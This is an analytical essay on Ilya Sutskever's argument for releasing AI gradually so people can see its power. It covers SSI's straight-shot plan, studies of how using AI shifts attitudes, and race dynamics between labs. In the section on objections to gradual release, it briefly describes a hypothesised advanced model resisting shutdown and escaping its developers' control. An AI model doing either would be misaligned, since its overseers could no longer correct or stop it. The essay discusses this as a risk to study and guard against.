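# Sutskever's "show the AI" argument for gradual release and cooperation on safety

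## Safe Superintelligence and its plan to release nothing before superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever's "show the AI" argument is that artificial intelligence should be released gradually, starting early, so that people can see what it does before it becomes very powerful. Sutskever, a computer scientist who heads the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), made the argument in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 25 November 2025. He argued that hardly anyone, including most of the people who build AI, can imagine AI much stronger than what they already know. He also predicted that as AI became visibly stronger, rival companies would begin to cooperate on safety and governments would want to act.

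Sutskever's argument for gradual release fits poorly with the plan of the company he runs, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). SSI set out in 2024 to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to release nothing before then.

### The founding of SSI and the straight shot

Sutskever trained under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2012 the two of them and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, the image-labelling network that many in the field treat as the start of modern AI. Reuters' *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024) describes Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling, the idea that AI improves as developers give it more data and computing power. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, became its chief scientist, and co-led its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping very advanced AI under human control. OpenAI had promised that team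 a fifth of its computing power, but according to TIME the team sometimes struggled to get it. *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Sutskever joined three other board members in removing the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, publicly regretted it within days, and left the company in May 2024.

A month later he announced SSI with Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. SSI's founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, calls the company the first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". A straight shot means building superintelligence directly and selling nothing on the way. According to GZERO Media, Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI would "not do anything else up until then". He added that by "safe" he meant safe as in nuclear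 safety, not "trust and safety", the term internet companies use for content moderation.

Sutskever said the plan would insulate SSI from the market. A company that sells a model has to run it for customers, keep adding features and respond to rivals' launches. All of that uses up researchers and computing power, and it can push the company to launch earlier than it would like. Sutskever called this a "competitive rat race", which TIME read as his sharpest criticism of OpenAI up to then. In September 2024, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that SSI had found "a mountain" different from the one he had been climbing, and that the most important safety work would come at the top, once the whole approach to AI had changed. If so, products built before then would contribute little to safety.

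SSI sells nothing, so it has no revenue and has relied on investors so far. Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence*, published at the launch, called the business plan, "or lack thereof", the most intriguing thing about the company. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup* that SSI raised $1 billion in 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. It raised another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to a timeline in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) by the forecasting firm FutureSearch. Meta then tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused, Gross left for Meta, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

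In the interview, Patel asked how SSI could compete on $3 billion when, by public estimates, OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever had already argued that the larger companies' totals are misleading because much of the money goes to running models for users, sales staff and product features, which makes the difference in research funding "a lot smaller". That does not fully answer the question, since the estimate covered only experiments. He also said that the big companies split their research among many projects, while SSI could concentrate on testing a few ideas. On how SSI would make money, he said the answer would "reveal itself".

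### What Sutskever said about the plan in November 2025

About 43 minutes into the interview, Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight for superintelligence. "Maybe," Sutskever replied. He saw merit in staying out of day-to-day competition, but said the plan might change because timelines might turn out to be long, which he called a pragmatic reason, and because there was value in "the best and most powerful AI being out there impacting the world".

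Sutskever did not explain why long timelines would force a change, but the obvious reason is money, because a company without revenue cannot wait indefinitely. Later in the conversation he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person, and to surpass people as a result, was "5 to 20" years away. Even five years is a long time to rely on investors' money, so by his own estimate there is a fair chance that the pragmatic reason will apply.

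Patel pressed Sutskever on why the straight shot was SSI's default, given that OpenAI and Anthropic defend selling weaker models as a way for the public to get used to AI and prepare. In favour of the straight shot, Sutskever said that the market exposes a company to difficult trade-offs, and that it is "nice" to be able to come out only when ready. Against it, he said that the only way to communicate powerful AI is to let people see it. An essay about what AI will do may be interesting, he said, but watching an AI do it is "incomparable". This would be a reason for SSI "to not be quite straight shot". He called the two considerations "opposing forces" and did not say which was stronger.

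Patel then argued that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he doubted that superhuman AI would be an exception. Sutskever neither accepted nor disputed the comparison. He said that "even in the straight shot scenario" he imagined a gradual release, that gradualism would be part of any plan, and that the only question was "what is the first thing that you get out of the door".

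This answer brings the two plans closer together, but by less than it first appears. If SSI built a superintelligence in private, then opened it to a few hundred users and slowly to everyone else, the release would be gradual, but the first system any outsider used would already be a superintelligence, with no weaker version to learn from beforehand. About ten minutes later, Sutskever said that he now placed more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", and a straight shot followed by a staged rollout would only be incremental.

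Sutskever's most direct statement about the company came in the same passage. He said that he had changed his mind over the past year and that the change "may back-propagate into the plans of our company", adding that he was hedging "a little bit". Back-propagation is the standard procedure for training neural networks. It carries the error in a network's output backwards through the layers to work out how each should change. Sutskever meant that his new view might affect what SSI does. He did not announce a decision, give a date or say what SSI might show.

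The interview contains one more sign, though a weak one, that Sutskever's position on the release plan had shifted. In 2024 he told Bloomberg that SSI was "special" because its first product would be the safe superintelligence. When Patel asked in 2025 what distinguished SSI's way of making superintelligence go well, he named its technical approach and did not mention the release plan.

### A superintelligence that learns on the job

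Sutskever is confident that any release would be gradual because he has an unusual picture of what SSI would release. Many people in the field aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do, or learn to do, the full range of human intellectual work. Sutskever told Patel that the term arose as a reaction to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs that could beat Garry Kasparov and do nothing else. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, later seemed to be the way to achieve generality, because more of it made models better at more or less everything at once. He thinks the ideas of AGI and pre-training together "overshot the target" by leading people to expect a finished mind that already has every skill. A human being is not an AGI by that standard, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, which they make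 up for by continual learning, or learning from experience throughout their lives.

Sutskever described the system he has in mind as "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", a great student who knows little and is then sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel contrasted this with OpenAI's charter, which as he recalled it defines AGI by the ability to do every job, and asked whether Sutskever meant a mind that can learn to do every job. Sutskever said yes, and agreed that such a system would join an organisation much as a new employee does. He expected its deployment to include a period of learning by trial and error.

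If that is right, no developer could finish the system in the laboratory before releasing it, because the system would gain much of its ability on the job. Tests before launch could measure how quickly and reliably it learns, but they would be much less useful for predicting what it could do after a year in a hospital or a bank. Its abilities would therefore be limited early in its release, whatever the company's policy.

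The length of that period would depend on how fast the system learns, and fast learning is what would make it superintelligent. Patel pointed out that copies of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. The model might then come to do every job in the economy without ever improving its own software. When asked whether he expected an intelligence explosion from this, Sutskever said that very rapid economic growth was possible but its pace was hard to know, because the world is large, its parts move at different speeds, and regulation might hold back deployment. His account supports the claim that release would start gradually, but it gives little reason to think people would have long to adjust afterwards.

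### SSI's record since the interview

SSI's first big public step after the interview came eight months later, on 27 July 2026, when the AI chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would give it access to its new Vera Rubin systems. This would raise SSI's compute "by an order of magnitude", which SSI expects to achieve within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). NVIDIA's announcement did not include the size of the investment, though eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) gives a reported figure of $5 billion. Estimates of SSI's total funding therefore differ. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts it at more than $7 billion, while FutureSearch's sum of the three known rounds is about $8 billion.

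The announcement still described SSI as a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product". This wording comes almost unchanged from the company's website, so it is weak evidence that anyone had reconsidered the plan and reaffirmed it. But the announcement was an easy place to mention Sutskever's change of mind if it had become policy by then. NVIDIA, an SSI supplier, also disclosed that it had invested after "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research", which the public had still not seen.

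For a few weeks in August, a launch looked close. Early that month Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model in August. The Chinese-language report 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) shows how rumours then spread. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just gained access to the most important model release of the year. He did not name the developer, but his firm has also invested in SSI, and readers inferred that he meant SSI's model. A day later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) repeated Baker's claim that the launch would come by early the following week. It also included talk of what the model could do and an estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress. SSI confirmed none of this, and August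 ended without a launch.

SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by 14 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). Nothing had appeared by early December either. FutureSearch gave a 5% chance that SSI would release anything before the end of the year. Its longer forecast gives a 42% chance that SSI will show nothing through 2028, and a 30% chance that the first thing it shows the public will be a research publication or demonstration. These forecasts are one firm's judgements, based on very little information. The page with the longer forecast also wrongly dates Sutskever's interview to July 2026, alongside the NVIDIA deal, when he had already softened his position on releases eight months before the deal.

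Nothing SSI has done in public since November 2025 suggests that Sutskever's stated change of view has changed the company's policy. This need not be inconsistent, since SSI may have nothing ready to show. Sutskever told Patel that the company was investigating promising ideas which might or might not prove correct. His comment on the NVIDIA deal, that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up", suggests that the large training runs still lay ahead. He argues for showing people powerful AI, and showing them an untested idea at small scale would not do that.

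Secrecy also explains some of SSI's silence. Sutskever said in the interview that he had opinions about how to make machines learn as people do, but that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail", since companies no longer discuss all such ideas freely. SSI stayed out of the market to escape competitive pressure, but competition still seems to limit what it will publish. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and others keep releasing stronger systems, so the public is seeing powerful AI without SSI's help. SSI could add to this by showing people the fast learner Sutskever describes, if it manages to build one and that learner proves as different from existing models as he expects.

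## The argument, premise by premise

Sutskever twice argued for showing people powerful AI in his interview with Patel. He first gave it as a reason for SSI to depart from a strict straight shot, then argued for it again when Patel asked how SSI planned to make superintelligence go well. He did not set out the argument in steps, so the numbered version below is a reconstruction, and he might divide it differently.

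1. The problem with AGI is its power, and people find that power very hard to imagine in advance, even if they build AI for a living.
2. Describing powerful AI does little to help them imagine it, but seeing it does.
3. People who see how powerful AI is will change their behaviour.
4. They will become more cautious and more willing to cooperate.

Therefore, developers should release AI incrementally and in advance.

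Sutskever said he was predicting how people will react, and added "We'll see if I'm right." He also stated his conclusion mildly, as a change in emphasis.

### Imagining powerful AI and seeing it

Sutskever compared thinking about AGI to talking about being old and frail. People can try to imagine it, but then they come back to a reality in which they are not old. He thinks most people who work on AI have the same trouble imagining future AI, because it will be too different from what they see day to day.

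Experts have misjudged technologies they were about to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two examples in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Both men were wrong about whether or when something would work, which is not quite the same as failing to imagine its effects. Still, the examples make it plausible that AI researchers' daily work is a poor guide to what comes next.

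The comparison with old age gives less support to the claim that seeing AI is enough. Young people see old people all the time, and by Sutskever's account they still cannot imagine being old. Watching a powerful AI may not be enough to understand it either. People may have to live with it first, which would be a reason to let them use it in their own work rather than only show them a demonstration.

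When Patel began to say that release helps communicate the idea of powerful AI, Sutskever corrected him, "Communicate the AI, not the idea." He contrasted reading an essay with watching an AI at work, which makes the second premise plausible, but his claim that seeing is "the only way" to communicate powerful AI is too strong. Before ChatGPT existed, Yudkowsky credited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Elon Musk's tweets about it with making AI risk more acceptable to discuss.

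Vivid description can also make other kinds of risk feel closer. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives in futures with different policies on science funding or satellite cybersecurity. Compared with a plain vignette, the personal stories made the risks feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect. They also shifted attitudes to policy, by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. The experiment did not cover AI risks or compare stories with seeing the real thing, so Sutskever could still be right that seeing works better.

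A bigger difficulty for him is that showing people today's flawed AI could make them less worried about stronger AI. He told Patel that AI does not feel powerful to the people who work on it "because of its mistakes". Earlier in the interview he had described asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first. Anyone watching this would probably conclude that the system is weak, even if it does very well on hard tests.

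Sutskever also expects the methods companies were using in 2025 to "go some distance and then peter out" without producing the system he has in mind. If he is right, the models people can see are not early versions of the system they need to imagine. The fast learner he hopes to build might not impress people at first either, since it would know little at release. They would have to watch it for some time to notice how quickly it was learning.

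Sutskever's best reply is probably that people can learn more from a series of releases than from one. Someone who has used three generations of a model has seen many of its mistakes disappear and has some reason to expect more to go. This is a reason to release models incrementally rather than give a single impressive demonstration. But people would still have to extrapolate from the systems they know to a much stronger one, and he thinks they are bad at that.

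### Whether people act on what they see

At the start of the interview, Patel remarked on how normal it felt for the world to be investing 1% of GDP in AI. "We get used to things pretty fast, it turns out," Sutskever replied. He was talking about investment figures, which people see only as large numbers in the news. If the same were true of AI itself, it would undermine his later prediction, since people who get used to each new model have little reason to change their behaviour. But when Patel suggested that life would go on feeling much the same to the average person "even into the singularity", Sutskever disagreed. He expected AI to spread through the economy and people to feel its impact very strongly.

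This is a reasonable distinction, but people can also get used to things that affect them strongly. Gradual release may make this more likely, because it turns one large change into many small ones. Sutskever did not discuss that possibility.

Yudkowsky had a different reason to doubt that people would react in time. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did not report it, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, a student who was alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argued that people do not want to look foolish, so they all try to appear calm while checking how the others react. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave because everyone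 hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.

He argued against waiting for a clear sign before starting work on alignment. He said that advances in AI would be like smoke, and that nothing would serve as the fire alarm. People can always argue that a new achievement was easier than it looked, as they did after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Releasing AI to the public works partly like a fire alarm. When millions of people use the same model, each knows that the others have seen it too, which is not true of a model kept inside a laboratory. This supports Sutskever's argument. But people who have seen the same model may still disagree about what it implies for the next one, and Yudkowsky's point was about that disagreement.

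Yudkowsky and Sutskever disagree less about AI researchers than it first appears. Yudkowsky complained that leading researchers would accept that AGI was near only when they could see how to build it, when their own work no longer felt difficult, or when AI impressed them in ways that still felt magical. He thought AI wouldn't impress them that much until it was already AGI. Sutskever agrees that researchers judge AI by its flaws, but he expects that it will at some point start to "feel powerful", which will make AI companies "much more paranoid" about safety.

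Sutskever's argument depends on there being enough time between when AI starts to feel powerful and when it becomes too powerful for caution to help. He did not estimate how long that would be. Frightened companies could do a good deal to improve safety in several years, but if they have only a few weeks, they could become more cautious, as he predicted, and still make little difference.

Some of Yudkowsky's examples are out of date. He imagined sceptics shortly before AGI objecting that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and experts still disagree about how far away AGI is, as he expected. But AI impressed many people in the field before it became AGI, unless current models already count as AGI. Sutskever's prediction could also hold even if Yudkowsky is right that no sign will convince everyone, because it requires only that enough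 company heads, officials and voters change their minds.

Yudkowsky also worried about what he called the "law of continued failure". He argued that a country careless enough to protect bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not suddenly become competent after thieves reveal a hundred million of them. Similarly, governments and companies that have neglected AI risk might respond to a frightening system by doing something useless or harmful. This rule of thumb has exceptions, since airlines and regulators have repeatedly learned from crashes. Yudkowsky allowed for institutions that already do most things right and fail in only one or two respects, but it is debatable whether AI companies fit that description.

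### Experiments on using AI

The most direct experiment on whether using AI changes people's views found the opposite of what one would expect from Sutskever's argument. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age UK adults who already had ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. They asked everyone to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complex text. They encouraged a randomly chosen 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

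Afterwards, the people in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see it as beneficial, and no more worried about their own jobs. Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that using AI would make people more negative about it.

There are several reasons not to read too much into this. Help with an email does not demonstrate superhuman power, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was far weaker than the systems Sutskever meant. The participants had accounts, so few were seeing AI for the first time, although 23% said they never used theirs. They were also ordinary adults, not the heads of AI companies, whose behaviour matters most to his prediction.

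Even so, the experiment exposes a gap in the argument, because using AI can reassure people and Sutskever did not explain when it would alarm them instead. Companies usually release AI as a product designed to be helpful and pleasant to use. The public may therefore come to know AI as a useful assistant that sometimes makes silly mistakes, and not find it frightening.

The ChatGPT group became more supportive of government retraining programmes and placed themselves further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues think these participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about people who would not. If so, using AI increased their support for helping people cope with its effects and reduced their support for restricting it.

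Experiments with written information have had mixed results. Haslberger and colleagues cite Gallego and colleagues, who found that reading about the risks of technology made people more supportive of slowing technological change, and Zhang, who found that information about automation changed people's beliefs but not the policies they favoured. The technologies and questions differed too much for a fair comparison with the ChatGPT experiment. But if anything, reading about technology made some people more cautious and using ChatGPT made people less cautious, which is weak evidence against the view that seeing AI will make people more cautious.

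Surveys do not settle the question. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) uses data on US adults from August 2024 and finds that people who used generative AI expected better effects from AI than non-users did, but people who already liked AI may have been more likely to try it. The Sentience Institute found that Americans saw AI as more of a threat in 2023 than in 2021 and were more supportive of banning technologies related to sentient AI. ChatGPT came out between those dates, but so did much news coverage and public argument about AI, so the change could be due as much to what people read and heard about AI as to using it.

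Finally, people who change their behaviour may not become more cautious and cooperative. Someone who realises how powerful AI will be may decide to slow down or to try to get it before anyone else does. Evidence that people react to powerful AI is therefore not enough to support Sutskever's prediction that they will cooperate.

### Two other arguments for gradual release

Patel and OpenAI both defend gradual release, but for partly different reasons from Sutskever's. Patel compared AI with aircraft and Linux, arguing that release makes a system safer by exposing failures that its makers can fix. He could not think of another field in which engineers had made something safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. He added that gradual access would spread out AI's impact and help people prepare.

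OpenAI calls its policy of gradual release "iterative deployment". In 2023, when Sutskever was still OpenAI's chief scientist, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, "personally experience" its benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and regulate. This overlaps with Sutskever's argument, so what he described in 2025 as a change of mind brought him closer to the stated policy of the company he had left.

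OpenAI's current statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, puts more weight on learning from failures. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and it says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2 over fears of misuse. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticized the statement because he thought it tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

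A demonstration can provide the benefit that one of these arguments describes without providing the others. Suppose a company shows a model on live television repairing every security flaw in a government's tax system within an hour, without a mistake. Viewers would learn a lot about how powerful AI had become, which is what Sutskever wants. Engineers would have no failures to correct, so on Patel's argument the demonstration would do nothing for safety. It would warn society, but nobody would yet have adapted to working or living with the model.

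If thousands of firms used a model to check invoices, engineers would find plenty of mistakes to fix and the firms would learn to work with it, but few people would gain a stronger sense of AI's power. OpenAI's current statement also allows testing risky models in secure settings or limiting them to trusted users. Developers could learn from such tests while the public saw almost nothing.

Sutskever's argument supports only showing people AI, and a demonstration might do that with less risk than a release. To justify deployment, he also needs the claim that people will grasp AI's power only once they feel its effects in their own lives. His remarks about investment figures suggest that he believes this, but he did not say so directly. His aims may also conflict with OpenAI's. OpenAI wants people to adjust to AI comfortably, and people who have done so may see no need for the drastic changes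 in behaviour that Sutskever predicts.

The best-known objection to gradual release is that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to the first system able to overpower people. Nate Soares of MIRI raised a version of it when Sam Altman sent him a draft of the 2023 essay. According to the draft, releasing less powerful versions would help "avoid" having only one shot to get AGI right. Soares replied that deploying weak systems would not avoid this. The published essay uses "minimize" instead, but Soares didn't think that change went far enough.

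Soares and Yudkowsky worry that a failure at that point could be permanent. When a weak model misbehaves, its developers can switch it off, study what happened and train it differently. A model able to overpower people might stop them from doing so. It would also have options that no earlier model had, such as escaping its developers' control, so good behaviour in earlier models might be little evidence of how it would behave.

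OpenAI accepts part of this, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* objects that the company's plan for superintelligence still rests on unproven assumptions, which OpenAI should be responsible for proving. Steady progress would help, because each model would resemble the one before it, but even a small improvement could make a failure impossible to correct.

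The objection weakens Patel's argument most. After an aircraft crashes, investigators can examine the wreckage and engineers can change the design, but Soares argues that nobody may get that chance with a sufficiently powerful AI. The objection also weakens OpenAI's argument to the extent that the company relies on learning from failures. Society could still use the time before such an AI is built to adapt, although Soares doubts this too, because he expects sharp changes in AI's abilities however gradually companies release it.

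Soares's point that there may be only one chance to align powerful AI is much less of a problem for Sutskever's argument, because Sutskever wants people to realise how powerful AI will be, and they could do that without learning how to make it safe. If Soares is right, it becomes more important for companies and governments to take the danger seriously beforehand. But they would still need an alignment method that works the first time, and seeing weaker systems might not give them one.

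## Whether showing AI brings caution or a race

The main objection to Sutskever's argument is that a release shows rivals how valuable AI is as well as how dangerous, so they may speed up instead of becoming more careful as he expects.

### What rivals learn from a release

Sutskever conceded part of this. Patel suggested that if one company found the right approach to a human-like learner, its product would show everyone else how to build one. Sutskever replied that the method would not be clear, but "it will be clear that something different is possible, and that is information". He said other people would then try to work out how the system did it.

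Since Sutskever expects the current methods of SSI's rivals to stall, that information would be very useful to them. A large company cannot know whether a different approach would work until someone builds such a learner, and it has products to maintain in the meantime. A working learner from SSI would remove much of that doubt and give every rival a reason to redirect its money. Showing the system that Sutskever most wants people to see could therefore intensify the race more than showing any other.

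The best-known case is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. Google had also built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had let outsiders try it only in limited tests. In December The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and a factual mistake in Bard's launch advertising contributed to a one-day fall of about $100 billion in the market value of Google's parent company. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories. Anthropic, which had chosen not to release an early version of Claude in 2022, released Claude in March 2023.

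Google learned from ChatGPT's release how many people wanted such a chatbot and that a competitor was willing to offer one. It already knew that the chatbot was technically possible. So a release can speed up a race even when rivals learn little about the technology. If SSI released a new kind of learner, its rivals would learn about both the technology and the demand.

ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 also made people more cautious. In March 2023 Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. In May Sutskever and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. But no leading company paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company. Evidently, people can worry more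 about AI while competing harder to build it.

Sutskever sees some benefit in rivals copying each other. When Patel asked why the gains from a human-like learner would not all go to the company that built it first, Sutskever answered that after past advances other companies had "scrambled" to make something similar and then pushed prices down. He expects this to happen again, with companies specialising in different kinds of work. That may ease the worry about one company becoming too powerful, but it depends on companies rushing to copy each other, which also makes a race likely.

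A race to catch up may not keep AI companies close together. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that companies have stayed close largely because catching up has so far been easier than building on a lead. If that changed, coming second might be worth very little, and a company that saw a rival's breakthrough would have even more reason to hurry.

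### Sutskever's case for convergence

Sutskever thinks rivals will cooperate anyway because they will come to want the same thing. He told Patel that "in the end there will be a convergence of strategies". As AI becomes more powerful, he expects it to become "more or less" clear to everyone that companies must find a way to talk to each other. He also expects them to want the first real superintelligence to be aligned and to care for sentient life, care for people, be democratic, or some combination of these. He later explained that he mainly meant alignment, though he thought companies would probably converge on a technical approach too.

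Sutskever has a point, because AI companies have a stake in the safety of each other's products that ordinary competitors lack. If a misaligned superintelligence caused a catastrophe, the companies that had lost the race would suffer too. A company could therefore gain by giving its rivals a good safety method, even if it did not intend to slow down. Cooperation of this sort is much easier to achieve than an agreement to stop racing, and Sutskever's prediction is more plausible if he meant sharing safety methods.

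Mowshowitz objected that Sutskever had described agreement only on a goal. Companies that share a goal may still disagree about how to reach it, and there may be no workable way. If every company wants an aligned superintelligence and trusts itself most to build one, the shared goal becomes a reason to race. Mowshowitz also wrote that the idea of people becoming more responsible and cooperative as AI advances did not match what he had seen so far. He still thought Sutskever had most of the overall strategy right, but found the part about alignment shallow.

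### An illustration with two companies

A simple hypothetical example shows how a demonstration could lead to either caution or a race. Two companies each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. They split a prize worth V if they make the same choice, but a company that races alone takes all of it. If either company races, there is a probability p of a disaster that destroys the prize and causes each company a loss of D.

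If both companies hold back, each gets V/2. If only one races, it expects (1 − p)V − pD and the other expects −pD. If both race, each expects (1 − p)V/2 − pD. The table shows the results for one company when D is 20.

| What the companies believe | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration: V = 10, p = 5% | 5 | 8.5 | 3.75 | −1 |
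| The risk looks greater: V = 10, p = 30% | 5 | 1 | −2.5 | −6 |
| The risk and the prize both look greater: V = 40, p = 30% | 20 | 22 | 8 | −6 |

Before the demonstration, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although each would get more if both held back. If the demonstration raises only their estimate of the risk of disaster, from 5% to 30%, a company does better by holding back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. But if the demonstration also convinces them that the prize is worth 40, each company again does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both still race despite the higher estimated risk.

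The effect of a demonstration therefore depends on whether it changes beliefs about the risk more than beliefs about the prize. If a rival holds back, holding back is the best response only when the risk p is greater than V/(2(V + D)). That threshold is about 17% for a prize of 10 and 33% for a prize of 40, so a 30% risk is enough for the smaller prize but not quite enough for the larger one. Once the risk exceeds 50%, no prize is large enough to make racing against a rival that holds back worthwhile.

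Fear makes restraint easier, but a company always needs some trust in its rival, because if it holds back alone, it gives up its share of the prize and remains exposed to the disaster. With a prize of 10 and a risk of 30%, a company should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 47% chance that its rival will too. At a risk of 50%, that threshold falls to 20%. Inspections or rules that bind both companies could provide the trust, but watching a powerful model at work could not. Pessimism about coordination can also be self-fulfilling. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, Mowshowitz said that assuming coordination is impossible is one of the biggest barriers to it, because people who believe this do not try.

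The example leaves out another reason to race. A company may fear that its rival's AI is more dangerous than its own, and so want to win. There was a similar rivalry in OpenAI's early years. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk left the organisation in 2018 saying that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build it himself.

### Ways of showing AI

A company can show what its AI does without giving everyone access to it, and rivals learn more from some methods than from others.

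| Way of showing AI | What the public learns | What governments learn | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | What the system does in everyday use, including its mistakes | The same, with early evidence of misuse and economic effects | What it can do, how many people want it, and anything they can gain by training on its answers |
| Access for selected parties | Little at first hand | A lot, if they or organisations they trust have access | That the capability exists, and much more if they have access |
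| Live demonstration | A vivid impression of the system at its best | The same, with little idea of how reliable it is | That the result is possible |
| Published test results | Little without an expert to explain them | Figures they can compare between models, if they trust the tests | How far behind they are |
| Publication of methods | Almost nothing | How easily others could build the system | How to build it |

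Publishing methods is the form of openness that helps rivals most and does least for public understanding. Sutskever argued for publishing less long before he argued for showing people AI. In January 2016, weeks after the founding of OpenAI, he wrote to Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. If AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

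OpenAI published this email in March 2024, while Musk was suing the company, to show that he had agreed. He had replied "Yup". Sutskever's reasons included recruitment as well as safety. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* also quotes his remark that sharing everything was still the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term.

The email is compatible with what Sutskever said in 2025, since a company can let people use a model while keeping its training methods secret. Secrecy would slow rivals down, though they would still learn that something new was possible, and it works only if the company can protect its secrets. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argued that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their research and their models' weights,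 the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence, and the companies could not slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely, so it gave technology and security firms access to strengthen their defences. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, and offered up to $100 million in credits. Microsoft's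 cloud service listing, *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)*, gives priority to defensive cybersecurity.

In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a general release would need safeguards against misuse that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Later models in the series also stayed restricted, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to Mythos 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

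These terms were meant to keep the model away from attackers, but they hid little from competitors. Google builds rival models, and as a launch partner it could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic also published its test results and a long account of how the model finds, reproduces and repairs security flaws. Any AI company could see that the capability existed and guess what it would be worth.

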